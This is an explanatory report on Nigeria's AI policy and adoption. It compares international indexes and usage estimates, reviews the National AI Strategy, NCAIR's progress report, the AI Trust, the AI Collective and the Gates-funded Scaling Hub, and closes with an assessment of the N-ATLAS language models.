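Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) names Nigeria among five African countries that recently adopted AI safety measures, which fits its high score for trust and safety. The low score for public services is partly a worldwide problem, since only 18 percent of the countries in the index require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. But Nigeria also did badly on public sector adoption in the Oxford Insights index, where it beat only Morocco among the seven countries compared here. The first index measures whether AI is used responsibly and the Oxford index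 measures whether digital technology is used at all, but together they suggest that the Nigerian government is better at making AI policy for the country than at running its own services with AI.

Nigeria appears to have improved greatly since the first edition in 2024, when it scored 7.21 and came 80th. Dataphyte's *Nigeria trails Benin, Senegal in responsible AI* reported then that the country lacked comprehensive safeguards. The government has since adopted a national strategy and issued more detailed rules on personal data, both within the period that the new edition covers. However, the researchers also changed their method to distinguish more sharply between having a policy and implementing it. As with the Oxford Insights index, some of the jump may therefore reflect the new method rather than progress. Relying on one expert per country also adds some uncertainty, because a more persistent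 expert may find more evidence.

The Center singled out Nigeria as a "bright spot" for teaching people about AI while protecting children's data. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* welcomes the recognition but says responsible governance takes much more, including independent oversight and openness about how public bodies use AI.

Nigeria ranks first in Africa on the index, but the continent has the lowest average score of any region, at about 22. Nigeria would not have made the top five in Latin America, where all five countries scored above 52. Across the 39 African countries, the Global Center on AI Governance counted 170 cases of a country having a policy on one of the index's topics, and only 21 percent of these policies were legally binding.

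### Use

Policy scores don't measure how many people use AI. The usual source for that is Microsoft, whose data the IMF economists used for their figure of about 9 percent for sub-Saharan Africa. Tech In Africa's *Microsoft AI Report* gives undated but apparently more recent rates of 21.1 percent for South Africa, 13.4 percent for Egypt and 10.9 percent for Morocco. Its summary gives no rate for Nigeria but mentions a goal of capturing 43 percent of Africa's $136 billion in AI productivity gains by 2030, or about $58 billion.

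The data come from Windows computers, so Microsoft adjusts them for the share of computers that run Windows and for how much people use phones instead. Where most people go online by phone, this adjustment can affect the final estimate more than the data do.

Suppose that of every 100 people in a country, 10 use a Windows computer, 50 use only a phone, and 40 are offline. Microsoft sees that 4 of the 10 computer users use AI. If phone users use AI at the same rate, another 20 people use it, and the country's rate is 24 percent. If only one in ten phone users uses AI, the country's rate is 9 percent. The Windows data would be the same in both cases.

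This probably makes the estimate less reliable for Nigeria than for South Africa, where computers are more common. Microsoft can observe little of the phone chatbot use that the World Bank found among Nigerian firms. The estimate could be too high or too low. Phone owners without a computer tend to be poorer and may use AI less, but free chatbots may be spreading faster on phones than AI tools are on computers.

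Even an accurate rate wouldn't show how much of their work people do with AI.

### Investment

Kenya's start-ups raised $638 million in 2024, nearly 29 percent of the African total, according to figures that Iida and colleagues quote from the consultancy Startup Genome.

If that percentage is comparable with the IMF paper's 84 percent for Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa together, the other three shared about 55 percent, or about $1.2 billion. An equal split would be about 18 percent each, but the split may have been quite uneven, because one or two large deals can change a country's share in a market this small.

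Per person, however, Kenyan start-ups raised far more than Nigerian ones. Kenya has roughly 57 million people, so its start-ups raised about $11 per person. Nigeria has roughly 230 million people, so even if its start-ups had raised the whole $1.2 billion that went to Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa, they would have raised only about $5 per person.

These figures cover start-ups of every kind, so they are at best a rough guide to investment in AI. They also stop at 2024, before the national AI strategy, and can't show whether Nigeria's position improved or worsened in 2025 and 2026.

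### Why the measures disagree

The table puts the main results side by side. A dash means that none of the sources above gives a figure.

| Country | IMF preparedness, 0 to 1 (2023) | Oxford Insights world rank (2025 edition) | Responsible AI score, 0 to 100 (Nov 2023–Sept 2025) | People using AI, Microsoft (undated) | First national AI strategy (as of April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | – | 52 | 41.3 | 13.4% | 2020 |
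| Kenya | 0.45 | 68 | 39.5 | – | 2025 |
| Mauritius | – | 67 | 26.3 | – | 2018 |
| Morocco | – | 86 | 35–37 | 10.9% | – |
| Nigeria | 0.34 | 70 | 45.9 | – | 2025 |
| Rwanda | 0.44 | 74 | – | – | 2022 |
| South Africa | 0.50 | 65 | 29.7 | 21.1% | in preparation |

South Africa has the highest known rate of AI use in the table and the best preparedness score, but no finished strategy. Its people and companies already had computers, internet connections and office jobs, and evidently started using AI without waiting for a strategy. Nigeria has a strategy and a better score for responsible AI, but neither does much for Nigerians without a reliable internet connection. Morocco's rate of AI use is not far behind Egypt's, although Morocco has a very low score for policy capacity and Egypt has a perfect one. These examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a good policy score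 doesn't guarantee widespread use.

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. A ministry can write a strategy in a year, while a country may need a decade or more to extend its power grid or improve its schools. A government that has recently become serious about AI will therefore rise first in the indexes that reward policy documents. This charitable reading of Nigeria's results may be right. If it is, the country's scores for infrastructure, public services and use should start to rise over the next few years, and its high policy scores will look much less impressive if they don't.

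A country's size also matters. Rwanda is small, and its weakest pillar in the Oxford Insights index is development and diffusion, which depends partly on having a mature AI industry. Nigeria has about sixteen times as many people and, as one would expect, scores much higher on that pillar. But Rwanda is well ahead on the IMF's preparedness index, which covers conditions such as skills and regulation.

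If 9 percent of Nigerians used AI, the same as the regional figure, Nigeria would have about 21 million AI users. South Africa's rate of 21.1 percent, in a population of roughly 64 million, gives about 13.5 million. Nigeria would then have many more users, although a typical South African would be more than twice as likely to use AI. A company selling an AI app might reasonably choose Nigeria for its number of users, but an economist estimating how much AI will raise a country's output per worker would look at the rate.

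Stanford University publishes two versions of its Global AI Vibrancy Tool for much the same reason, one based on totals and one on figures per person. The tool covers research, talent, infrastructure, the economy and other areas, which makes it closer to a ranking of AI economies than any of the indexes above. South Africa is the only African country among the 36 in the 2025 edition, and it ranks last on totals, according to Bizcommunity's *How African countries rank on AI competitiveness in 2026*. Nigeria may be missing because Stanford lacks enough data on it, so its absence doesn't prove that it would have ranked below South Africa.

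## What do the national strategy, the AI Trust, the AI Collective and the Scaling Hub do?

Nigeria owes much of its high score for AI policy to its National AI Strategy, a plan for 2025 to 2029 that the ministry published in September 2025. Three other initiatives should help carry it out. The National AI Trust would raise money and steer investment, the AI Collective connects researchers, companies and civil society groups, and the Nigeria AI Scaling Hub looks for AI tools that have worked in pilots and tries to spread them.

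The Collective has run training and events since 2024. The hub opened its first competition in June 2026, and no winners are publicly known. The cabinet approved the Trust in February 2025, but in August 2026 its designers were still discussing what it should do, who should choose its members and how to pay for it.

### Who wrote the strategy, and when?

The strategy began at a workshop that the ministry held from 15 to 18 April 2024. According to a progress report by NCAIR (2026), the government's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, about 120 Nigerian experts at home and in the diaspora wrote the first draft there. Tijani's foreword to the same report describes the group as "Nigerian and international", so some may not have been of Nigerian descent. The ministry then took comments from reviewers and the public until January 2025, according to the OECD's *National Artificial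 Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database.

NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists 151 contributors, though one entry appears to be a duplicate. Many are academics at Nigerian universities, and 22 worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Huawei. Huawei had seven, more than any university. These companies know the technology well, but they also sell the computing power and software that a national AI plan may lead a government to buy. The list doesn't show how much each person influenced the text.

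Sources date the strategy differently because the government presented it more than once. TechCabal's *Unveiling Nigeria’s AI Collective Ecosystem* describes its official launch at an AI Collective event in Lagos in April 2025. Two months after the launch, Digital Watch's *Nigeria launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation* still called it a draft. The OECD dates publication to September 2025, and the name of the file on NCAIR's website includes the date 19 September 2025.

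NCAIR therefore counts its "two years" of the strategy, which ended in April 2026, from the workshop. The final strategy was published 17 months into that period, only seven months before the progress report.

The evidence behind the strategy is even older. Dozens of its references have the access date 13 June 2024, fifteen months before publication, and AI systems improved a great deal in those months.

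### Goals, targets and money

The strategy has three broad goals, which are economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. The OECD describes five pillars that should turn them into action:

- infrastructure, including high-performance computing centres and clusters that run on clean energy;
- an AI "ecosystem" of partnerships, trained people and innovation hubs;
- adoption in farming, health, education, finance and public services;
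- responsible AI, with a group of ethics experts and a way to assess AI systems;
- governance, with an independent regulator and a framework for managing risks.

The strategy lists obstacles including unreliable infrastructure, low broadband coverage, a shortage of specialists and the emigration of many of those Nigeria trains. It also puts public spending on research and development at about 0.2 percent of GDP, compared with a world average of 2.2 percent.

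Its targets are harder to take seriously. One is to give AI-related skills to at least 70 percent of the workforce aged 16 to 35, with women making up half. Nigeria has about 84 million workers, so even if only a third were that young, the target would mean training nearly 20 million people.

Another target is to cut unemployment by five percentage points. Under its current definition, the National Bureau of Statistics put the unemployment rate at 4.3 percent in mid-2024, so a cut that large is impossible. The drafters may have been thinking of the bureau's older definition, which also counted people who worked only a few hours a week as unemployed.

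The OECD's summary gives no overall budget for the strategy. At the end of the 2024 workshop, the ministry announced $3.5 million in seed funding, according to Inside Business' *Nigeria’s AI Strategy Receives $3.5m Seed Funding*. Partners provided $1.5 million directly, and the Nigerian company 21st Century Technologies invested $2 million in a pilot programme. The foundation Luminate, one of the partners, later promised $1.5 million to the AI Collective. This may well be the same money, so adding the two announcements together could count it twice.

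$3.5 million spread over 20 million young workers comes to less than 18 cents each. The strategy can succeed only if other budgets pay for most of it.

### What does the two-year report count?

The progress report is called *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy*. Its lead technical editor, Olubunmi Ajala, runs NCAIR and advises the minister. Its content lead, Olubayo Adekanmbi, heads Data Science Nigeria, a non-profit that helps to manage the AI Collective. Both worked on the strategy. The report is a useful catalogue of what people in Nigerian AI have been doing, but in it the government and its partners are assessing their own work. According to the OECD, an evaluation is planned but has not happened yet.

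NCAIR's most quoted number is 700,000. This is the number of Nigerians "AI-trained" on the report's dashboard, but the number "reached" in the preface and the skills chapter. "Reached" can mean much less than "trained", since it can include people who open an online course and leave after ten minutes.

The programmes with a published number in the skills chapter don't add up to 700,000 either.

| Programme | People, according to NCAIR | Kind of training |
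|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's skills programme | 350,000 | AI skills; 43,000 certificates issued |
| 3MTT | 135,000 | digital skills of many kinds, including AI |
| Data Science Nigeria's bootcamp | 32,000 | machine learning |
| DeepTech Ready | 16,500 | advanced AI |
| DevsInGovernment | 2,000 | data, digital and AI skills for civil servants |
| Three smaller programmes | about 320 | AI development and AI for the media |
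| Total | about 536,000 | |

The remaining 164,000 people may have attended events that NCAIR lists without attendance figures. The total may also count some people more than once, because a student could attend both the bootcamp and DeepTech Ready, which Data Science Nigeria also delivers.

Microsoft's programme accounts for about two-thirds of the listed total, but it issued only one certificate for every eight participants. If only those with a certificate count as trained, the total falls to about 229,000, assuming one certificate each. Leaving out 3MTT as well, since many of its students learn skills other than AI, such as software engineering or cybersecurity, leaves about 94,000. That would still be a respectable number for two years, but it is less than a seventh of the headline figure. None of these figures measures how much people learned.

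The 3MTT figure of 135,000 is at least plausible as a later total, since PwC published an earlier count of 106,225 learners in the first two cohorts. However, the PwC passage contains the phrase "our government", so it probably comes from the same officials and isn't independent confirmation.

NCAIR's investment figure has a similar problem. The report describes $1.85 billion as committed in one place, as having "flowed into" Nigerian AI in another, and as "total AI investment" on the dashboard. About $1.6 billion of it is for data centres and $270 million is venture capital. The three data-centre projects with a stated price, by Kasi Cloud, MTN and Equinix, total only $507 million. NCAIR counts seven new data centres, so the others may account for some of the gap. Companies also use data centres for email, banking and video, so not all of the data-centre money is investment in AI.

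Some of the achievements are older than the strategy. NCAIR includes among them a research scheme that supported 45 researchers and start-ups. *45 Nigerian Startups Selected for NAIR N5 Million Grant Scheme* (Aimuengheuwa, 2023) reported the selection on 20 December 2023, four months before the workshop. Applicants had sought up to ₦5 million each that October and November, according to Techpoint Africa.

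Other numbers are hard to take at face value. NCAIR cites a survey by Google and the polling company Ipsos in which 88 percent of Nigerian adults said they had used AI chatbots. Microsoft's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa is about 9 percent. Different questions could explain part of the gap, but the respondents were almost certainly better connected than the country as a whole, because many Nigerians have no internet connection.

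NCAIR also reports that Nigeria went "from zero to 20" peer-reviewed AI papers in 18 months, while the dashboard shows more than 230 pieces of Nigerian AI research. The zero can't be a count of everything Nigerian researchers had published. NCAIR counts more than 5,000 participants in 92 teams in the coding contest Codefest. That is an average of about 54 people per team, so most of them probably signed up without competing.

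Tijani and Adekanmbi both warn readers not to credit the strategy with everything in the report. Tijani writes that not every activity "can or should be attributed directly" to it, and argues that a good strategy helps by giving people direction and confidence. That view is reasonable but very hard to test. Google, Microsoft and Meta run AI training in many countries, and some of what NCAIR lists would probably have happened without a strategy. A planned evaluation could try to separate the strategy's effects from what would have happened anyway, for example by asking companies whether it changed their plans.

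### The National AI Trust

On 4 February 2025, the ministry announced that the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, had approved a National AI Trust, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025) describes a body of ten AI experts and two ministers, Tijani and the minister responsible for science. The Trust would raise money, oversee AI development in Nigeria and steer investment towards important parts of the economy.

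NCAIR's April 2026 report lists the Trust among the achievements of the previous two years, under the heading "Nigeria Establishes National AI Trust", and the OECD entry describes it as active. But two months after NCAIR's report, Tijani was in London asking experts how to design the Trust.

The London meeting took place over two days in June 2026 at Warwick Business School, where Tijani once studied. The school reports that the guests included Nigerian officials, people from Microsoft, Goldman Sachs, UBS and Jaguar Land Rover, and representatives of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science. Its academics gave talks on how other institutions are set up, what skills the Trust would need and how it could stay independent.

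The meeting seems to have produced ideas and contacts rather than decisions. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's own account, *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*, calls the meeting a significant step but lists no members, budget or agreed structure. Digital Policy Alert changed the Trust's status from "adopted" to "under deliberation" on the date of the meeting.

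Two more meetings followed in Nigeria, in Lagos on 29 July and in Abuja on 4 August. CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* describes the Trust as a body "being established under a presidential directive". CcHUB, or Co-Creation Hub, is a Lagos organisation that supports technology companies, and it leads the research and design work for the Trust with support from the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity. The participants discussed four topics:

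- the theory of change, meaning how the Trust's work would lead to better results for the country;
- legal longevity, or how the Trust could outlast the government that created it;
- financial independence;
- selection legitimacy, or how to choose the experts so that others accept them.

These topics for discussion cover almost everything an institution needs to function. Eighteen months after the cabinet's approval, the Trust had a mandate in outline, but no experts or funds had been announced. Its legal basis was a cabinet decision and a presidential directive, which a later president could reverse without asking parliament. The OECD classes the initiative as non-binding.

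The legal question is urgent because Nigeria is due to hold a presidential election in 2027. At the London meeting, Tijani argued that the Trust would survive a change of government if it could "demonstrate impact and show its value". To do that, it would need to start work soon. A law fixing its powers and its members' terms would protect it better, but passing one could take longer than the present government has left.

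The Trust could also find it difficult to stay independent. Warwick Business School reports that it will be separate from the government, yet two ministers would hold seats on it. If the Trust also relies on the ministry for money, its experts may hesitate to criticise the ministry's projects. If it relies on companies for money, they may expect a say in where investment goes.

The choice of CcHUB raises a related concern. Tijani led the organisation before becoming minister, according to the ITU's *Commissioner — H.E. Dr ‘Bosun Tijani*, so his former organisation is designing the body that should oversee AI in his field. There is no evidence of anything improper, and few Nigerian organisations know the technology sector as well as CcHUB does. The ministry could reassure sceptics by publishing how it chose CcHUB and letting someone else select the ten experts.

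### Is the Trust the first of its kind?

Tijani said in London that "this has never been done before", and iAfrica reports that he called the Trust the first institution of its kind in the world. The OECD database entry also uses the phrase "first-of-its-kind", but that isn't independent support, because a national contact point added the entry and an OECD analyst only updated it later.

Other governments have set up expert bodies for AI. The United Kingdom created an AI Council of outside experts in 2019 to advise ministers. Abu Dhabi set up a council in January 2024 to oversee policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. The intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa has formed a 15-member Africa AI Council, and NCAIR lists Nigeria's seat on it as an achievement.

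A narrower version of the claim could be right. The British council gave advice but did not raise money for AI, and Abu Dhabi's is part of the government. A trust that is independent of government, raises money, guides investment and also supervises how people use AI would be unusual. There may be a good reason for that, since a body that has to attract investors could find it awkward to be strict with them. Whether Nigeria's Trust is new depends on which of these powers it gets, which its designers haven't decided.

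### The AI Collective

The AI Collective, which Tijani announced at the end of the April 2024 workshop, is already active. It has no legal powers and doesn't need any. ITWeb Africa reports that NCAIR and its parent agency manage it with three organisations: Lagos Business School, which handles research and training; Data Science Nigeria, which promotes start-ups and innovation; and the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), a non-profit that supports the media.

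The money comes from Luminate, a foundation that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up. It promised $1.5 million over three years to the three managing organisations, according to Nairametrics (2024). An equal split would give each about $167,000 a year, enough to pay a small team and run some events.

The results match the budget. CJID's statement, which allAfrica republished as *Cjid Awards Ai Advocacy Grants to Strengthen Responsible Ai Governance in Nigeria* (2026), puts the membership of the Collective's "community of practice" at more than 600. Members join one of several groups, for civil society, the media, researchers, technology professionals, or students and people early in their careers. NCAIR lists what the Collective had produced by April 2026:

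- an open online repository of Nigerian AI projects, data and tools;
- a survey of 500 people on how Nigerians see AI;
- six editions of a newsletter called the monthly digest;
- a video course for business leaders, with more than 20,000 views;
- a webinar on AI in health care with 220 participants;
- workshops for journalists, lecturers and civil society groups, including one for more than 120 people.

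The survey could be valuable because Nigerian policymakers have little evidence on what ordinary people think about AI. Lagos Business School plans to break down the answers by gender, age, place, literacy and employment. If its 500 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the whole country and about 10 points for a group of 100, such as respondents who can't read. If 50 percent of that group said they distrust AI, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. The survey can therefore detect only large differences between groups.

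In July 2026, CJID gave advocacy grants to seven civil society organisations, including TechHer, the Cedar Foundation for Disability and the Dataphyte Foundation. Each will run a campaign or project for the people it knows best. CJID's statement doesn't give the size of the grants. The projects were to start over the following weeks, so their results are not yet known.

One of CJID's programmes trains reporters to investigate technology companies and how governments regulate them. The ministry is among the bodies these reporters would scrutinise, and CJID is its partner, which could make CJID too cautious in the training. The choice of Dataphyte is a good sign, because its journalists wrote critically about Nigeria's record on responsible AI in 2024.

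The Collective can't yet show that its work has changed anything outside its own community. The numbers of views, members and participants measure activity. A better test would be whether a company adopted AI after taking the course, or whether the government changed a rule after a campaign. Such effects are hard to trace for any network, and it would be unfair to expect many of them for half a million dollars a year.

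### The Nigeria AI Scaling Hub

The Scaling Hub is meant to find promising tools that might otherwise end after their pilots and connect them with the government agencies that could use them nationwide.

The government has announced the hub at least twice. Akintaro (2025), in *FG signs $7.5 million agreement with Gates Foundation*, reported on 3 June 2025 that the government had signed an agreement with the foundation. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy presented the signing as a launch in *Nigeria Launches AI Scaling Hub in Collaboration with Gates Foundation*. The partners met in August 2025 to draw up a plan, according to TechAfrica News' *Nigeria AI Scaling Hub Charts Strategic Roadmap for National AI Integration* (2025). Tijani inaugurated the hub on 26 June 2026, almost 13 months after the agreement.

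At its inauguration, the hub opened a competition, the Scaling AI for Development Challenge. According to ThisDay's *Gates Foundation Pushes AI for National Devt* (2026), it is for tools that have already succeeded in pilots and can bring measurable improvements. The ministry's 2025 announcement named health, education and farming as the main sectors, and the competition adds financial services and public administration. The coverage doesn't explain how the judges will decide whether a tool has succeeded.

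That detail could determine whether the hub does any good. In the Kano clinics, for example, health workers and outside reviewers liked the AI, but it didn't clearly improve care. A competition that accepted user satisfaction as proof would probably select such a tool. Requiring a comparison with people who didn't have the tool would prevent some bad investments, but it would also exclude small Nigerian companies that can't afford a trial. The hub could solve this by paying for the comparison as the first stage of each project.

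### How far does the Gates money go?

The Gates Foundation promised the hub up to $7.5 million over three years. The money is for technical assistance, computing, policy support and partnerships, according to *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (Oluokun, 2026).

The Gates Foundation's public list of grants shows a smaller amount so far. *Pan-Atlantic University Foundation* (2025) records $4,625,024 over 35 months from November 2025 for a national platform that spreads AI in health, farming and education. Lagos Business School, which runs the hub, is part of Pan-Atlantic University. The other $2.9 million or so may come through later grants or go to other partners. The words "up to" also allow the foundation to spend less.

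The hub opened its competition after seven of the 35 months had passed. If choosing the winners and signing contracts takes another six months, less than two years will remain to spread the tools.

Even the full $7.5 million is small for a country of 230 million people. At $124 per pupil, it would pay for one year of the Benin City chatbot programme for about 60,000 pupils, with nothing left for farms or clinics. The hub can therefore only help state governments find, test and adopt tools, and the states would have to pay for the teachers, computers and electricity.

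The Gates Foundation has given more to a similar hub in Rwanda. The foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) records $7,374,838 over 34 months for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. That is about 51 cents per Rwandan, compared with 2 cents per Nigerian from the grant to Pan-Atlantic University, or 3 cents if the foundation pays the whole $7.5 million. Some costs, such as writing guidelines, don't depend on a country's size. But Rwanda's hub could plausibly take a tool to every clinic in the country, while Nigeria's will probably have to start with a few states.

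Tijani's model for the hub is financial technology, the one technology he considers "extremely successful in Nigeria". He argued at the inauguration that payment companies did well because government, regulators, banks, universities and development organisations all invested in the same field, and that AI needs the same treatment. The comparison is less helpful for AI tools that earn no money. Payment companies earn a fee on every transfer, so private investors had a reason to fund their growth, but a tool that helps a village health worker diagnose malaria may save lives without earning anything. The government is then the only likely customer.

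### Criticism and reliance on foundations

Criticism of the government's AI funding began before most of these initiatives had started. In 2024, the government and Google launched a ₦100 million fund for ten start-ups that use AI. It met with a backlash, according to Techpoint Africa's *$1.5M AI fund*. The backlash is understandable because the fund was small. At the exchange rate Techpoint Africa used, it was worth about $60,000, or $6,000 per start-up. Google also offered up to $3.5 million in cloud computing credits, according to NCAIR. These may have been worth more to the start-ups than the cash, although the start-ups could spend them only with Google.

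Tijani replied that the government was "pooling resources together" from local and foreign partners, and pointed to the $1.5 million from Luminate. This only partly answered the complaint. Techeconomy explains that Luminate's money funds the three organisations that run the AI Collective, so start-ups would not get capital from it. The minister also defended the government's large foundational projects, saying they would eventually help solve national problems, including poverty.

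The larger concern is how much Nigeria's AI policy depends on foreign donors. Besides the Scaling Hub, the Gates Foundation has supported two of the organisations that shape this policy. The Gates Foundation's *Co-Creation Hub* (2024) records a grant to CcHUB, which is now designing the AI Trust. The Gates Foundation's *Data Science Nigeria* (2024) records a smaller grant to Data Science Nigeria for an AI governance and policy framework. The table lists the main grants whose amounts are known.

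| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Pan-Atlantic University Foundation | $4.63 million | Scaling Hub | 35 months from November 2025 |
| Google.org | Nigerian non-profits | about $2.1 million | AI skills and online safety | not stated |
| Luminate | Data Science Nigeria, Lagos Business School, CJID | $1.5 million | AI Collective | three years from 2024 |
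| Gates Foundation | CcHUB | $1.44 million | AI in digital public services | 13 months from October 2024 |
| Gates Foundation | Data Science Nigeria | $0.1 million | AI governance and policy framework | 12 months from November 2024 |

These grants total less than $10 million, a small sum for both the donors and the Nigerian state. Donors often take risks that a government can't, and without them the Collective and the hub might not exist. But the same few organisations in Lagos receive most of the money and help write the policy, and one of them, Data Science Nigeria, also helps report on the policy's success. The people involved have little reason to say publicly that a project has failed.

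The grants will also end before the strategy, which continues to 2029. Luminate's three years of funding end around autumn 2027, and the Gates grant to Pan-Atlantic University ends in October 2028. Neither the ministry nor the donors have announced who would pay for the Collective or the hub once the grants end.

The government also funds related work. NCAIR lists more than ₦30 billion for university centres that help researchers turn ideas into products, and ₦12 billion for research groups on the digital economy. At the exchange rate implied by NCAIR's figures for Google.org, these are worth about $21 million and $8 million, several times the foundations' grants. If the ministry spends this money as planned, foundations would not be the only funders, but it would still be fair to say that they pay for most of what the Collective and the hub do, and for the design of the Trust.

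Tijani's more recent answer is that businesses should take over where government and donors stop. At an Oxford Global Think Tank event, he called private investment essential for turning the government's reforms into jobs and companies (Jeremiah, 2026, *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*). Investors may well fund AI in banking, retail and telecommunications, but they are less likely to pay for it in village schools and public clinics, where the Scaling Hub hopes to do the most good.

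When he inaugurated the hub, the minister said success would depend on whether AI helps a farmer to produce more or a teacher to reach more pupils, not on "how many strategies we write or partnerships we announce". This is a fair standard for judging the ministry, which has published many figures on training, investment and events, but none yet on harvests or exam results from the Scaling Hub's projects.

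## What are N-ATLAS and ATLAS Umoja, and how well do they work?

The ministry hopes that N-ATLAS and ATLAS Umoja, two of its six initiatives, will let people ask a chatbot questions aloud in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. Many Nigerian farmers and traders would find that easier than typing in English.

N-ATLAS is a set of five AI models that Nigeria's government released in September 2025. Its text part works much better in Nigerian languages than the American model it is built on, but the best general models know more about Nigeria, even when people ask in Nigerian languages. ATLAS Umoja is a July 2026 agreement by five African governments to work together on language AI. Its launch announcement names no budget, model or dataset.

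### Why AI is worse at Yoruba than at English

Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, where Nigerian languages are rare. Hausa has 63 million speakers, Yoruba 45.7 million and Igbo 33 million, according to *Sometin Beta Pass Notin* (Ogun, 2026). But better-resourced languages with as many speakers have 10 to 1,000 times as many Wikipedia articles as Nigerian languages do, according to *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026).

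Afolabi and colleagues, of Amazon's cloud business and Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria, measured the effect by asking eight models 100 questions on population and health statistics. They asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four Nigerian languages. On average, the models got about half of the British and American answers right in English and about 27 percent in Yoruba. For Nigeria, they got 20 percent right in English and 11 percent in Yoruba.

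The models therefore give worse answers to a Yoruba speaker who asks about Nigeria, because they are worse at Yoruba and lack many Nigerian facts in every language. The missing facts matter more in this test, since the gap between countries was 30 points in English, while scores on the Nigerian questions fell 9 points when the language changed from English to Yoruba. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English raised their scores by only about 2 points.

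Yoruba text also takes more computing to process than English because language models split it into more tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from text that is mostly in English and other large languages, so common English words get their own tokens, while most Yoruba words are split into pieces. "We are doing nothing" is normally four tokens, but a Yoruba version, "A kò ṣe ohunkóhun", might become nine: A, k, ò, ṣ, e, ohun, k, ó and hun.

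The exact split differs from model to model. With these numbers, a company that charges by the token would charge more than twice as much for the Yoruba sentence. The model would also take longer to write it, and a conversation in Yoruba would sooner reach the limit on how much text the model can handle at once.

### How Awarri built N-ATLAS

The government's AI centre, NCAIR, developed N-ATLAS with the Nigerian company Awarri. Tijani presented it in New York during the United Nations General Assembly, according to Open Source For You's *Nigeria unveils open source N-ATLAS AI model to champion African languages* (2025). The name stands for "Nigeria – Automatic Transcription and Language Systems" in the licence, but TechAfrica News (2025) expands it as the Nigerian Atlas for Languages & AI at Scale.

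One of the five models can answer questions, translate and write text in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The other four turn speech into text, one for each of the three Nigerian languages and one for Nigerian-accented English. A voice assistant would need a speech model to transcribe the question, the text model to answer it, and a program to read the answer aloud, which N-ATLAS doesn't have.

Building a language model from scratch takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, so Awarri adapted Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the document that accompanies the text model, the company collected about 918,000 examples of a request and a good response, then adjusted the parameters to make such responses more likely. About 318,000 examples were in English and 200,000 in each of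 the three Nigerian languages, for a total of about 392 million tokens.

Some of this text was machine-translated. Awarri translated open datasets with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models, then had people check and correct the results. The company also generated examples from Nigerian web sources such as Punch News and BBC Pidgin. Machine translation gave Awarri far more Yoruba text than it could have found online, but N-ATLAS will also have learned any mistakes the checkers missed.

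The vocabulary has 128,256 entries, as many as Llama 3's, so N-ATLAS probably splits Yoruba words into as many pieces as Llama does. Awarri recommends using no more than 8,092 tokens at a time. At the rates in the example above, that fits about 2,000 short sentences in English but only 900 in Yoruba.

For speech, Awarri adapted Whisper Small, OpenAI's 244-million-parameter speech recogniser. NCAIR's *Igbo ASR* and *Hausa ASR*, which document two of the speech models, list public datasets and recordings of speakers from all six of Nigeria's geopolitical zones. The 120 hours given in both documents is the training time, not the amount of speech used.

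N-ATLAS covers only a few of Nigeria's languages. Nigerians speak more than 500, but researchers have mostly worked on Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin (Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues, 2025, *Ibom NLP*). N-ATLAS also leaves out Pidgin, which has about 80 million speakers by Ogun's count. This may matter less than it seems, because Pidgin comes largely from English and general models handle it well. In the Nigerian part of Afolabi and colleagues' test, switching from English to Pidgin lowered scores by less than 3 points.

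### Testing the text model

Awarri asked people to rate the text model's answers from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.21 for English, 3.98 for Hausa, 3.87 for Igbo and 2.69 for Yoruba. Nearly two-thirds of the ratings were for English, which needed testing less than the other three languages did.

Some of Awarri's scores are also odd. The 140 Hausa ratings average a perfect 5.00 for usefulness, but only 3.72 for accuracy. For bias and fairness, Hausa scored 1.11 and Igbo 4.01. Awarri doesn't say whether higher is better on this measure, but either way the model did badly in one of the two languages.

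Two months after the release, *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (Ajayi, 2025) provided a better test, comparing N-ATLAS with Llama 3 on a shortened version of AfroBench, a collection of tests for 64 African languages. The tests include sorting news by topic, answering questions about a passage, solving maths problems and translating. Several parts of AfroBench come from researchers in Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds data and tools for African languages.

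The table gives Ajayi's average scores out of 100. In the last column, the prompt also included five to seven worked examples.

| Language | Llama 3 8B | N-ATLAS | N-ATLAS with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 |

Part of N-ATLAS's improvement over Llama probably has little to do with Nigerian languages. On the English reading test, N-ATLAS scored 68.4 and Llama scored 30.8, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four answers. Llama 3 can read English much better than that, so it probably had trouble with the test's format.

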